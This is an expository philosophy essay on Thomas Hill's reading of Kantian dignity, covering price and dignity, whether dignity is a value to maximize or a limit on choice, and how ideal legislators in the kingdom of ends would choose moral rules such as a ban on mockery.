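# Thomas Hill on Human Dignity: A Rule for Moral Deliberation in Kant's Kingdom of Ends

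## Kant on price, dignity and the kingdom of ends

Thomas E. Hill Jr. (1937–2026) was an American moral philosopher best known for his work on Immanuel Kant, especially Kant's claim that persons have dignity. Kant made the claim in a short German book of 1785, and it has since spread widely. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), for example, holds that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. But the word alone does not settle what to do when protecting some people means harming others. Hill thought that dignity governs how we may reason about such cases, and that we can work out the rules by asking what ideal lawmakers would adopt for everyone. His answer is relevant to any conflict in which one side stands to gain more than the other loses. That could one day include conflicts between humans and digital minds, which are possible minds that run on computer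 hardware and may have experiences, reason, or both.

### One principle, three formulas

Kant was looking for the supreme principle of morality, and he thought it had to be a categorical imperative, a command of reason that binds us whatever we want. Most practical advice depends on what we want. For example, "Do not lie, if you want to keep your good name" gives a reason only to people who care about their good name. The moral command forbids lying even if no disgrace would follow.

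In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says there is only one categorical imperative, but he states it in three main ways. (Scholars cite the book by the volume and page of the standard German edition, so 4:429 marks the same place in every translation.) The first formula, at 4:421, tells us to act only on a maxim we could will as a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy of the form "in circumstances of this kind, I will do this in order to get that." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* breaks the test into four steps, in which you state the maxim, imagine a world where everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature, ask whether such a world is conceivable, and then ask whether you could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

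Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he never will. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, including his, so his maxim fails at the third step. A policy of never helping anyone passes the third step, since people could survive in a world without kindness. It fails at the last step because the person who adopts it will sometimes need help himself.

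At 4:429 Kant gives the formula that most readers remember, that we are to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By humanity he means rational nature, not the human species. Rational nature includes the capacity to set goals and pursue them by reasoning, and he addresses the command to every rational being. The formula allows us to use one another, within limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a taxi driver with a horse. Both can carry a passenger, but the passenger must treat the driver in a way the driver could rationally consent to, for example by paying the agreed fare. The false promise also violates this formula, since the lender cannot share the purpose for which the borrower is using him.

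The third formula starts from the idea that a rational will gives itself the moral law it is subject to, which Kant calls autonomy. If every rational being must think of himself as making laws for all, we arrive at the idea of a community, a "systematic combination of various rational beings through communal laws" (4:433), which Kant calls the kingdom of ends. (The translation is Allen Wood's, though he prefers "realm of ends".) Its members are ends in themselves, meaning that each gives every rational agent reasons for respect, whatever that agent wants. They also have private ends, but to picture the kingdom we abstract from the content of those ends and from the personal differences between members. Each member both makes the laws and is subject to them. Kant adds that the kingdom is only an ideal, but that we are to act as if we were already legislating in it (4:438–439).

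Kant insists that the three formulas express the same law, but interpreters have never agreed on how that can be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most straightforward view is that each formula, properly applied, yields the same duties. Kant recommends the universal law formula for strict moral judgement and values the other two for bringing the law closer to intuition and feeling.

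### What has a price and what has a dignity

As von der Pfordten (2009) points out in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, the famous passage on dignity (4:434–436) comes in the middle of the discussion of the kingdom of ends, not under the humanity formula, where many readers expect it. This placement matters for Kant's subsequent argument.

Kant holds that everything in the kingdom of ends has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, something else can replace it as an equivalent. A thing has dignity if it is "elevated above all price, and admits of no equivalent".

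Kant distinguishes two kinds of price. Things that serve common human inclinations and needs, such as skill and diligence in labour, have a market price. If a carpenter falls ill, the customer can hire another of equal skill without losing anything that mattered to the job. Things that please us although we do not need them have what Wood translates as an affective price. Older English versions call it a fancy price, the wording McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*. Kant's examples are wit, lively imagination and moods. An amusing dinner guest can likewise be replaced by another who is just as amusing.

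He contrasts both with keeping one's promises and benevolence from principle. These have an "inner worth", and nothing in nature or art could replace them. Kant insists that this worth lies in the disposition, not in results. By disposition he means maxims that are ready to show themselves in action even when the action does not succeed. A person who makes a sacrifice to keep a promise loses none of this worth if keeping it does nobody any good.

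So far dignity seems to belong to moral conduct, but Kant then extends it to persons in a sentence scholars still argue over. He says that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, have dignity (4:435). His reason is that a rational being can be a lawgiving member of the kingdom of ends only through morality. A being that merely followed its needs would be subject to the laws of nature like anything else, whereas a rational being can give itself a law and obey it because it is its own.

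The last step explains why lawgiving confers dignity rather than being just an admirable trait. Kant writes that nothing has worth except the worth the law determines for it, so the lawgiving that determines all worth must itself have an unconditioned and incomparable worth. He concludes at 4:436 that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of every rational nature.

Kant moves quickly from the claim that something is the source of all worth to the conclusion that it has dignity. The inference looks better if he means that the source does not belong on the scale of worth at all, just as nobody could usefully measure the metal bar that once defined the metre against itself. It fails if he means that the source must contain a very large amount of worth, since the bar was the standard for every other length without being the longest thing in the world.

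In *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, Kumar (2021) distinguishes several rival readings of the source of this dignity. Christine Korsgaard and Wood trace it to our capacity to set ends, while Henry Allison, Jens Timmermann and Barbara Herman trace it to the capacity for morality. Paul Guyer traces it to freedom, Richard Dean to actually having a good will, and Oliver Sensen to the moral law's demand for respect.

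### A value to increase, or a limit on choice

All of these readings leave open the practical question that matters most for hard cases. Is dignity a value so great that we should produce or protect as much of it as we can, or does it limit how we may choose, whatever we are trying to achieve?

On the first view, dignity would be something to maximize. We would choose whatever yields the largest total, and a larger gain would make up for any loss. Suppose a food bank volunteer has one van and one free evening, and can take dinners to forty households in the north of the city or sixty in the south. If only the number of dinners matters, she would drive south. She would even take back twenty boxes she had already delivered in the north if this let her hand out thirty in the south.

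If dignity were a value to be maximized, and each person contained a vast quantity of it, Kant's ban on trading dignity for things with a price would still hold. No amount of money or comfort could justify destroying a person. But the ban would not obviously protect one person against five others, since the five have dignity too. A maximizer could agree with Kant that persons are priceless and still kill one to save five. If dignity is instead a limit on choice, saving more people does not by itself justify the killing, because the one has a claim against being used that does not weaken as the number who could be saved grows.

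The phrase "no equivalent" can mean either that nothing with a price can replace a person or that nothing at all can, not even another person. When Kant adds that dignity stands "infinitely far above all price", he suggests that dignity is at the top of a scale that includes price. But in the same sentence he denies that we can bring dignity into any "computation or comparison" with price, which suggests that the two share no scale.

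Kant comes closer to an answer elsewhere in the book. He calls humanity the "supreme limiting condition" on everyone's freedom of action (4:431), and he says we should think of the end in question "not as an end to be effected" but as something never to be acted against (4:437). The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Korsgaard's example of self-preservation. People do not normally set out to produce their own survival, but it is an end for them in the sense that it keeps them from doing things like picking fights with mobsters.

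But Kant also says that leaving others alone is not enough, and that we must try, as far as we can, to further their ends (4:430). In a footnote at 4:436 he treats the kingdom of ends as something our conduct can help make real. The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly describes another sense in which humanity is an end, which is that we cultivate it, somewhat as a person whose end is to be a pianist pursues it by playing. If we should further these things, it is natural to ask why we should not further them as much as possible.

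On balance the text favours a limit on action, but it does not settle the question. The remark at 4:437 rules out the idea that we should bring about as many rational beings as we can. It is less decisive against someone who wants to protect as many existing persons as possible and accepts a violation now to prevent several later. In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader argues that we should speak of the status of humanity, not its value, and understand that status in terms of what duty requires. This would remove the temptation to treat humanity as something to be maximised. Hill moved in a similar direction with a different argument.

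### Thomas Hill and his "broadly Kantian" theory

Hill wrote his doctorate at Harvard under John Rawls, whose theory of justice also asks what principles people would choose under idealized conditions. He taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 1968 to 1984 (UCLA *In Memoriam*, 2026) and then joined the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he explained in the closing essay of a volume in his honour that he had chosen to work on specific issues instead of building a system. His account of dignity is therefore spread over almost fifty years of papers.

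"The Kingdom of Ends" (1972) treats Kant's ideal community as a point of view from which to assess moral rules. "Humanity as an End in Itself" (1980) discusses the humanity formula and the distinction between dignity and price. "Kantian Constructivism in Ethics" (1989) compares Kant's approach with Rawls's. "Making Exceptions Without Abandoning the Principle: How a Kantian Might Think about Terrorism" appeared in 1991. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Thomas E. Hill, Jr. (1937-2026)* (2026), Hill's former student Karen Stohr drew attention to the cautious "might" in the subtitle.

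These papers are among the eleven in *Dignity and Practical Reason in Kant's Moral Theory* (1992). Hill spends little time in them testing maxims for contradiction. In a review of the book, extracted on its page at The Great Thinkers, Wood observes that Hill plays down the universal law formula and finds the greatest theoretical power in the other two formulas.

Hill states his position most plainly in two later texts. In *Respect for Humanity*, his Tanner Lectures at Stanford in April 1994, he describes Kantian dignity as "an unconditional and nonquantitative value" that sets firm limits on what people may do to one another, even in a good cause. His last full statement on the legislators is a chapter in Kato and Schönrich's *Kant's Concept of Dignity* (2020). He imagines them as rational and committed to humanity in each person as an end in itself. In the chapter, he calls his proposal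 "broadly Kantian" and says it is not a strictly text-focused interpretation. He adds that the main idea stayed the same over the years while his understanding of its details changed.

In his Tanner Lectures, Hill sets aside Kant's absolute ban on lying and Kant's views on women, sex and animals, and does without a free will that exists outside space and time. He also gives up Kant's confidence that all reasonable people would agree on the same moral principles, and treats the Kantian procedure as a standard of conscientious judgement, which can still be wrong. Quoting Kant is therefore seldom enough to refute Hill. For the same reason, Hill cannot rely on Kant's authority where the text does not settle a question, and has to show that we have good reason to accept his own rules for reasoning about persons.

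## Dignity as a rule about what may be exchanged for what

Hill's rules for reasoning about persons start with what may be exchanged for what. If dignity "admits of no equivalent", as Kant writes, then some exchanges that seem worthwhile must be wrong. Hill asked which ones in "Humanity as an End in Itself" (1980), and he was still revising his answer in his last papers.

### What Hill means by humanity

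Hill reads "humanity" broadly. In the 1980 essay it covers the capacities to act on reasons and principles, to set ends, and to accept moral requirements that hold whatever one wants. His 2020 chapter in Kato and Schönrich gives more detail. Human beings can question things, look for evidence, and care whether their beliefs are clear and consistent. They remember, plan ahead and work out how to get what they want. They can also appreciate a landscape or a piece of music for its own sake. Hill therefore does not have to choose between Korsgaard's capacity to set ends and Allison's capacity for morality. On his reading, a cult that kept its members ignorant but let them choose their own hobbies would clearly damage their humanity, whereas it might not if humanity were only the capacity to set ends.

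In the same chapter, Hill separates humanity from dignity more sharply than before. Humanity is a property, the set of capacities just described. Dignity is a status, which Hill compares to a judge's. The rules of the court give anyone who holds that office the right to call a recess and the duty to be impartial. Similarly, a person's dignity consists of moral principles about how she should act and how others should treat her. In The Great Thinkers' extract, Wood described the 1992 book as resting on a "fundamental moral fact", the incomparable worth of every rational agent. By 2020, Hill denied that dignity is a metaphysical ground for anything.

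As late as 2016, Hill wrote that a shared commitment to dignity motivates the ideal lawmakers. He also corrected this view, and came to think that they are committed to humanity as an end in itself and that their principles create the status of dignity. This removes a circularity, since nobody can adopt principles out of regard for a status that exists only once those principles are in place.

Kant denies that humanity is an end to be produced, and Hill agrees. If it were, people would be replaceable. For example, a health service that let one old man die and used the savings to help a couple have twins would achieve a net gain of one person.

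Kant does tell us to promote our own talents and other people's happiness, so Hill has to explain why this does not bring back the idea of a product. In 2020 he answers that Kant requires us to adopt these ends without fixing how much we must do for them. Refusing them altogether is a vice, but doing less than one could is not. Hill's example is Albert Schweitzer, who worked so hard for his patients in Africa that he could not develop his gifts for music and philosophy to the same degree. Hill's account does not imply that Schweitzer should have worked out which mixture of medicine and music would produce the most perfected humanity.

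Hill holds the same view of many things that are not persons. He says we can appreciate a beautiful valley without seeing it as something to produce, let alone in the largest possible quantity. Similarly, a music lover who treasures a late Beethoven quartet need not think the world would be better with ten thousand more of them. This helps Hill's case, because it means he is not inventing a special kind of worth just to prevent the value of persons from being added up.

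### Giving up a person for a thing, or for another person

Kant calls the worth of persons unconditional and incomparable, and both properties limit how someone may choose. "Unconditional" means that the worth does not depend on what a person is like or what anyone wants from her. In the Tanner Lectures, Hill explains that the respect we owe her does not depend on birth, rank, talent, achievement or, more surprisingly, moral goodness. So a chooser may not count a person for less because she is idle, useless or even wicked. "Incomparable" means that nobody can make up for the loss of a person by pointing to something of equal or greater worth gained in return.

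Hill holds that we may never give up something with dignity for something that has only a price. In his view, it does not matter how large the gain is or how many people share it, because dignity limits what even people with good aims may do.

The ban is narrow. Hill says that conscientious people will forgo wealth, health or happiness if they can get it only by doing what they are convinced is wrong, but that this does not commit them to thinking that morality generally requires a radical sacrifice of such goods. By the same reasoning, a town may build a concert hall with money it could have spent on safer roads, but it may not fund the hall by taking a resident's kidney and selling it.

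Hill only partly answers whether we may give up one person for another, or for several. He calls dignity nonquantitative, so two persons do not contain twice the dignity of one, and nobody may sacrifice one person on the ground that the total goes up. But he leaves some room for a person to lose out when others are at stake, since in the Tanner Lectures he describes the protections that persons would claim as "nearly absolute". In the 2020 chapter, he says that we may sometimes make an exception to a rule that protects people, provided that the reason is the concern for humanity behind the rule and not a utilitarian calculation. He tests this idea on hostage cases in his essay on terrorism.

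So for Hill, the greater combined value of several people cannot be a reason to sacrifice one person to save them. He leaves open which reasons could justify the sacrifice.

### Three ways to count a person

Two choices help show how Hill's position differs from two others that also treat persons as precious. In the first, someone must choose between one life and a great many small pleasures, each of them an ice cream on a hot day. In the second, the choice is between one life and two.

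| How persons count | One life against 1,000,001 ice creams | One life against two lives |
|---|---|---|
| Large sum: a person is worth 1,000,000 units and an ice cream 1 | The ice creams win by one unit | Two lives win, 2,000,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Ranking: compare persons first, and look at ice creams only to break a tie | The life wins, however many ice creams there are | Two lives win |
| Rule: no total, only limits on which reasons may count | Nobody may give up the life | The numbers alone give no answer |

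The view that dignity is a very large sum of value is the easiest to reject as a reading of Kant. Raising the sum does not help, because if a person is worth a billion units, a billion and one ice creams would justify a death. The more important objection is that if a person is exactly equivalent to a million ice creams, the person has a price in Kant's sense, even if a high one.

On the ranking, a person is above all price. We can write each outcome as a pair, with the number of persons first and the number of ice creams second, and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. So (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1,000,000,000), and (2, 0) ranks above (1, 1,000,000,000). If we instead called each person infinitely valuable, two persons would be worth no more than one, and a person with an ice cream no more than a person without, because in ordinary arithmetic adding to infinity still gives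 infinity. Anyone who wants persons to be beyond price and still wants numbers to count needs something like the pairs.

The ranking has a problem with risk. Suppose that driving to a concert carries a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian. If a person is worth the large sum, the expected loss is a tenth of a unit, and the pleasure of the first few bars of music would outweigh it. Under the ranking, persons always come first, so no amount of pleasure could justify even this tiny reduction in the expected number of living persons. Everyone would have to stay at home, unless some other way of spending the evening were slightly safer for someone.

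The rule does not automatically have this consequence. It forbids us to give up a person for a pleasure, and it is far from clear that a careful driver does that. But a ban on exchange does not settle which risks count as giving someone up. An opponent could fairly object that the rule avoids the problem only because it gives less guidance.

Hill's claim that dignity has no total must mean that there are no quantities of dignity to be equal or unequal, not that one life and two lives are equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus would break the tie, just as adding a pound to one of two equal prizes makes it the better prize. Adding an ice cream to the side of the one person would then settle the choice in her favour, which is absurd.

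Hill's word "nonquantitative" and his objection to utilitarianism together make a strong case for the rule over the other two readings. He rejects "unconstrained quantitative thinking", in which everyone's aspirations go into a common pool and a global maximizing strategy decides which to satisfy. He objects that utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, counts every person but may still sacrifice some of them completely for the good of others. The same objection applies to the ranking, which sacrifices one person whenever doing so would save two others.

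Some of Hill's language could support a ranking. He says that people give "high priority" to being respected, and priority is a matter of rank. "Unconstrained" could also mean that he does not object to adding people up within the constraints. I do not think either phrase restores the ranking, since a high priority for some protections does not imply that protections for different people can be summed. But "unconstrained" does suggest that Hill never meant to ban counting altogether.

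### The thin and the thick sense

Hill also had to explain where the ban on exchange comes from. In "Donagan's Kant" (1993), an article on the American philosopher Alan Donagan, he distinguished a "thin" and a "thicker" sense in which humanity is an end in itself. He used the distinction again in his second Tanner Lecture.

In the thin sense, we treat people as ends when we accept that moral principles get their authority from what everyone, reasoning together, would agree to. Hill takes this requirement on how we settle moral questions to imply that we have to listen to people who reject our position, argue sincerely, avoid manipulation, and invite criticism of our own reasoning. We should also teach children to think critically, since they will one day take part in moral deliberation.

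None of this forbids exchanging a life for pleasures. A group could listen patiently, argue honestly and still agree on a rule that lets the pleasure of a million ice creams outweigh a person's life. To exclude that, Hill needs the thick sense of dignity, which protects particular things, and he argues for it in steps.

Hill asks what people with very different backgrounds regard as most important about themselves and about how others treat them. He conjectures that when they reflect, most of their passing concerns will drop away, leaving such things as having a life, freedom, security, opportunities and self-respect. People think they have a legitimate claim to these things, not just a preference for them. Each person therefore has reason to propose rules that protect these things, and to hope that others will agree. Since nobody can reasonably insist on a protection that she refuses to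 others, the rules have to protect everyone.

Hill links the result to his 1980 essay, where he found several values in Kant's formula, including an honourable life, keeping one's rational capacities, a fair share of liberty, and symbolic expressions of respect. He now suggests that reasonable people would treat these values as nearly absolute and "not subject to trade".

The argument supports the ban without appealing to awe at persons, an appeal that Hill thinks would fail to convince many people and that Kant had no right to make. But it also makes the ban depend on what people in fact care about, which Hill admits is contingent. A critic might object that mountaineers risk their lives for a view and a sense of achievement, so people do trade life for pleasure. Hill could reply that the ban concerns what others may do to a climber, and that by risking her own life she has not agreed that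 others may risk it for their enjoyment.

The premise is less helpful when lives are at stake on both sides. If staying alive is among the things I care about most, I have reason to want a rule against killing me for someone's amusement. It is much less clear which rule I should want when someone will die whichever rule we adopt.

### Bader's argument that dignity is a status

Bader reaches a similar conclusion without relying on ideal lawmakers or on what people care about. He argues that, for Kant, good things are states of affairs that someone should bring about, such as a person's being happy or having a good will. A person is not a state of affairs. She exists before we act, and we owe her respect. Calling her valuable in Kant's sense is therefore a category mistake, and her dignity must be a moral status.

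Hill finds support in two puzzles in the *Groundwork*. First, Kant says that only a good will is good without qualification, but he also gives absolute worth to humanity, which bad people have too. Kant would be contradicting himself if absolute worth were a kind of goodness. Second, when Kant looks for something that is an end in itself (4:428), he considers things, animals and persons, but not happiness or the good will, the two things he regards as good in themselves. This omission would be strange if he were looking for what is valuable, but it makes sense if he was asking which existing beings have a certain status.

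Bader argues that if dignity were a value, even an infinite or incomparable one, we would be free to trade one person for two, because one person's dignity could still be compared with another's. He quotes the American political philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that if Kant had held such a view, he would have told us to minimize the use of people as mere means. We could then use one person to prevent two others from being used. This is the ranking from the table, and Bader thinks that anyone who grounds dignity in a value to be promoted will end up with it. The American philosopher David Cummiskey similarly argues that even if we cannot add up dignity, it does not follow that we may never sacrifice one person to save more.

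Defenders of value reply that some values call for honour rather than promotion. A pacifist who honours peace, for example, might refuse to fight even in a war that would prevent two later wars. Bader answers that this explains only half of Kant's ethics. Kant derives from humanity both a duty not to use people and a duty to help them. A value that we must honour accounts for the first duty, and a value that we must promote accounts for the second. But Bader argues that no single value can require both, because we respect beings that already exist and promote states of affairs that do not exist yet.

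This last step is the least secure. A gardener who loves an old oak will refuse to fell it and will water it in a drought. Bader can say that what she promotes is the tree's health, which is a state of affairs. But a defender of value can agree, and add that the tree's worth explains both why she should not fell it and why its health is worth promoting. So Bader makes a good case that a status can explain what may be exchanged for what, but he does less to show that a value could not.

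On this account, the status determines to whom our policies must be acceptable. We may take a clock apart to see how it works, but not a neighbour, because the neighbour belongs to the group across which our maxims must be universalisable. In the 1980 essay, Hill doubted that Kant could describe humanity as something "only negatively" conceived, a thing never to act against, and still derive positive duties from it. Bader sees no conflict, since a limit can also apply to doing nothing. For example, someone whose policy is never to interrupt his morning run has to make an exception when he passes an injured cyclist.

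By 2020 both Hill and Bader called dignity a status, although Hill still spoke of the special value of humanity, and Bader would object to the word "value". The dispute may be largely verbal, because in the Tanner Lectures Hill denies that we can simply find in humanity some property of being worthy of respect. Korsgaard, whom Bader lists among the philosophers who speak of the value of humanity, has also changed her view. In *Valuing Our Humanity* she recalls that she once took Kant's argument to show that humanity has something like intrinsic value, but later decided that he recognises only conferred value.

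### Where the rule gives no answer

Suppose a rescue pilot has fuel for one trip during a flood. A woman is stranded on a roof to the north, and two men are on a roof to the south. Whichever way the pilot flies, no one is used as a means, and no one is trading a life for something with a price. Hill's rule forbids the pilot to reason that two men have more dignity than one woman, but it doesn't settle where to fly.

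She also cannot apply the rule by refusing to give anyone up, since someone will be left behind whatever she does. Bader's account does not decide the matter either, because it seems that everyone could adopt either policy towards everyone, whether flying to the larger group or tossing a coin.

Most people would send her south, and perhaps they are right, but Hill cannot explain why by appealing to the larger total. Now suppose the pilot could reach the two men only by flying so low over the woman's roof that the downdraught would sweep her into the water. Many people who would send the pilot south in the first case would forbid it in this one, although the same number of people would die. Hill needs principles that distinguish such cases and that he can justify to the woman as well as to the men.

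## How the kingdom of ends is used to choose moral rules

Hill looks for moral principles by asking what rules the members of Kant's kingdom of ends would adopt. In *The Kingdom of Ends* (1972), he argued that the kingdom of ends formula combines the main ideas of Kant's other formulas and improves on the universal law formula, which commentators had discussed far more.

The legislators in the kingdom of ends choose rules rather than single actions. Suppose a hospital porter tells a patient's neighbours what is wrong with her. We can explain that this was wrong because he broke a confidence. But if someone then asks why confidences matter, or whether the rule still holds if the illness is infectious, we need a standpoint for judging the rule itself. In *The Kingdom of Ends as an Ideal and a Constraint on Moral Legislation* (2020), his chapter in the Kato and Schönrich volume, Hill brings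 in the legislators only at this point. He calls rules like the one about confidences mid-level principles, because they stand between the supreme principle of morality and a particular decision. He warns that the supreme principle is no "handy moral GPS". On his version, we should follow the mid-level principles that rational, autonomous people would endorse if they set aside personal differences and gave due regard to humanity in each person as an end in itself.

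### Who the legislators are

Hill's legislators must do more than pursue their aims efficiently, whatever those aims are, which is what economists often mean by "rational". They must also be willing to deal with others on terms that both sides can accept, so in the Tanner Lectures Hill prefers the word "reasonable". A con man who plans every detail of a fraud may be rational in the economist's sense, but he would not be a suitable legislator. The legislators are also autonomous, and do not accept a rule just because it is traditional, because a religious authority backs it, or because it favours their own group.

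Although the legislators set aside personal differences, Hill wants them to have a "sober and realistic awareness" of the conditions in which people will apply the rules, and to be sensitive to the variety of things people value. A legislator who loves mountaineering may not defend it by citing her own love of it, but she may point out that some people build their lives around a dangerous sport. How much she has to set aside depends on the question being considered. In *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles* (2007), a lecture at the University of Kansas, Hill describes starting with principles that apply universally, then moving to principles for human life as we know it, and then to rules for more local conditions. He expects the abstract principles to be quite general, somewhat indeterminate and often open to exceptions.

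All legislators have the same authority, and all are subject to the rules they make. The word "kingdom" obscures this. In *Moral Construction as a Task* (2007), Hill recalls the philosopher David Falk saying that he had warned the translator H. J. Paton about the word, but that Paton insisted on it. A German *Reich* need not have a king. Kant does give his a "head" with features that only a divine being could have, but on Hill's reading this head merely endorses the same rational principles as everyone else. In *All Kings in the Kingdom of Ends?*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also rejects the view that God alone is sovereign there, and reads Kant as wanting each of us to see herself as one of the sovereigns.

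As Hill explains in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism* (2001), "legislating" in the kingdom of ends just means that the legislators, who are perfectly rational, will that nobody act in a certain way. This makes it imperative for less rational people not to act that way. These are not criminal laws, and the kingdom has no penalties. Hill notices that if the legislators could not rationally will that everyone may do something, it does not follow that they would will a ban, because they might will neither. He therefore assumes that they have a will for or against every permission and prohibition we could put to them, and that they will a prohibition if and only if it is rationally necessary for them to do so. So anyone who proposes a ban has to show that reason requires it.

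The legislators also treat humanity in each person as an end in itself. In his Kansas lecture, Hill lists values that he thinks any rational human being would hold regardless of her circumstances. She would want to go on living, to choose and pursue her own ends, and to avoid severe pain. More controversially, he adds that she would want to treat other people in ways that respect everyone's capacity to reason.

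Finally, the legislators are ideally rational, but the people they make rules for, including themselves, are "often weak-willed and rebellious". So Hill has them first ask which rules would be best if everyone followed them conscientiously, and then how to change those rules for a world in which people break them. A rule against ever using force might suit the ideal world, but in ours it would leave peaceful people defenseless against anyone who broke it.

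Hill takes some of his ideas about rules for imperfect people from David Hume and John Stuart Mill. Shared rules let people rely on one another and can discourage cruelty and betrayal where criminal law would be clumsy or oppressive. But they cannot do this if everyone may break them whenever that seems to do more good. In *Making room for rules*, Adam Cureton similarly urges Kantians to learn from utilitarian work on publicly known rules. He thinks they have mostly ignored it because they regard basic moral principles as requirements of pure reason that cannot be tailored to human weakness.

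### From shared authority to protection

Someone who understands all this could still ask why she should think about morality this way. In his second Tanner Lecture, Hill replies that she probably already does, and he reconstructs two of Kant's arguments to show it.

The first is about conscientiousness. Suppose a nurse decides, after careful thought, that she must report a colleague's mistake. If she is conscientious, she will report it even if she loses a friendship over it. She could be wrong about what nurses have to report and still be conscientious, because she limits the pursuit of her own goods by a principle that she thinks any fully reasonable person would follow.

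The second argument is about duty. People disagree about which duties they have, but anyone who believes she has a duty thinks she ought to do it even if it gets her nothing she wants. There must then be a good reason to do it that doesn't come from her own aims, so she must be assuming some standard of conduct that is reasonable for everyone. Hill considers several candidates, such as obeying a particular god, living by the code of one's ancestors, obeying the law, and following one's natural sympathies, but people with different beliefs and backgrounds have no common reason to accept any of these. Fear of the neighbours might make it sensible to follow the ancestral code, but it would not make doing so a duty. The only standard left is the requirement to act within principles that everyone could accept on reflection. Since nobody has special access to those principles, people must work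 them out together by justifying their proposals to one another.

Hill argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on which principles he lists. He leaves out the utilitarian principle, although utilitarians also recommend it to everyone regardless of religion or ancestry. He rejects it earlier in the lecture because it could allow us to sacrifice some people's good completely to satisfy the preferences of others. A utilitarian could fairly reply that this objection assumes the kind of protection that the legislators were supposed to establish.

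Hill does not claim to have an argument that would persuade a person with no idea of duty. In *Moral Construction as a Task*, he concedes that appealing to our moral consciousness falls short of Kant's ambition to bind every agent who acts for reasons. Kant's argument would now be of very limited interest if only eighteenth-century Prussians had shared his conception of duty, but Hill thinks many other people share it.

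If everyone shares the authority to make the rules, a rule binds a person only if others could justify it to her when she, too, thinks as a legislator. Hill uses this requirement to argue from the thin sense in which humanity is an end in itself to the thick one. He reasons that people claim protection for what they care about most, and that they must grant others the protections they claim for themselves. Since not everyone has special skills or unusual merit, these protections must apply to people because they are human. Hill concludes that the legislators would endorse at least a presumption that everyone should be respected in these ways.

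Suppose a duke values his freedom and proposes a rule that protects the freedom of dukes. His proposal fails because he demands for himself what he refuses to others. A surgeon might propose a rule that protects the freedom of anyone with a rare skill. She could truthfully say that she would accept this rule even if she lost her skill, so the demand for reciprocity alone does not rule out her proposal. But she would also have to justify it to a hospital cleaner without any rare skills, who has as much authority over the rules as she has and as much reason to care about his freedom.

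### A ban on mockery

Hill often mentions the rule against mocking people for their race or religion. He treats it as a direct expression of respect for humanity and does not derive it in detail, but the steps can be worked out from his premises. A warehouse foreman might, for example, start every shift by imitating the way one of his packers prays, while the rest of the crew laughs.

One legislator proposes that nobody may mock another person as worthless because of race or religion. Another proposes that people may mock anyone as long as they do not touch the person. Before comparing the two rules, the legislators set aside their own attachments. A legislator who shares the packer's faith may not argue that it is the true one, and a legislator who finds all religion absurd may not argue that the packer deserves the jokes. But they may use what they know about people in general, for instance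 that many people build their lives around a religion, and that it is hard to answer back when the man mocking you also decides your shifts.

They then try to justify the permissive rule to the packer, but they can offer him only the crew's enjoyment. Hill's legislators do count other people's happiness as worth promoting, but a few minutes of amusement is a passing concern that people rank low when they reflect, while the packer would have to give up something they rank high. In a note to the Kansas lecture, Hill suggests that it seemed obvious to Kant that no rational person, as such, wants others to mock him as worthless. The foreman might reply that he has a thick skin and would not mind if the packer mocked him, but he has to set that personal difference aside.

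The legislators must also justify the ban to the foreman. He loses one way of entertaining his crew, but he gains the same protection and may still tease the packer about his football team. Since he has no complaint comparable to the packer's, the legislators adopt the ban.

Next they consider what happens when people break rules. Suppose the packer is in prison for a violent robbery and the man imitating his prayers is a guard. Has the robber forfeited his protection? In the Tanner Lectures, Hill asks more broadly whether someone can behave so badly that we no longer owe him any respect as a human being. He points out that luck gives people very unequal temptations and opportunities, and that the children of respectable parents sometimes turn to crime. Every system of punishment also makes mistakes, so a rule that allowed contempt for the guilty would in time expose some innocent people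 to it.

Hill wants the legislators to imagine this contempt vividly. His examples include branding, heads on pikes, striking people's names from the records and, in today's prisons, unrestrained verbal abuse from guards. He thinks the legislators would refuse to risk such treatment for themselves or anyone else, provided that a society could still defend itself, punish crimes justly and condemn them without it. He argues that it could. A judge can sentence the robber to ten years in prison without anyone jeering at him there, so the ban also covers the guard's abuse.

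The result is a strong presumption against mockery, though Hill allows that extreme circumstances could justify an exception. He wants people to teach and uphold informal rules like this one without calling the police. Interpreting the rule still takes good judgement, because it does not specify when teasing becomes mockery.

An argument for a ban on manipulation would start instead from the legislators' own debate. They already have to avoid manipulating one another, because someone who has been tricked into agreeing with a rule has not judged it to be justified. To extend the ban to salesmen and spouses, however, Hill would again have to appeal to what people care about.

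### Rawls's parties and the utilitarian code

Hill admits, "to the dismay of some of my Kantian friends," that his theory resembles Rawls's theory of justice in structure. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for a society's main institutions if they were in an "original position", where nobody knows her own talents or social circumstances. Each party tries to get the best mix of primary goods for herself. These are useful for almost any plan of life, such as income, opportunities and the social basis of self-respect.

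Rule utilitarians also imagine people choosing rules for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), full rule-consequentialists select rules solely by how good their consequences are, then use those rules to determine which kinds of acts are wrong. In 1712, the philosopher George Berkeley similarly held that we should frame rules with the public good in mind and let those rules guide our actions.

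| | Hill's legislators | Rawls's parties | Rule utilitarian legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves them | Humanity in each person as an end in itself | Primary goods for themselves | The greatest total welfare |
| How they treat their own position | They may not argue from it | They do not know it | They count their welfare like anyone else's |
| Why they would ban the foreman's jokes | Nobody could justify the jokes to the packer | Any of them might be the packer | The jokes do more harm than good overall |

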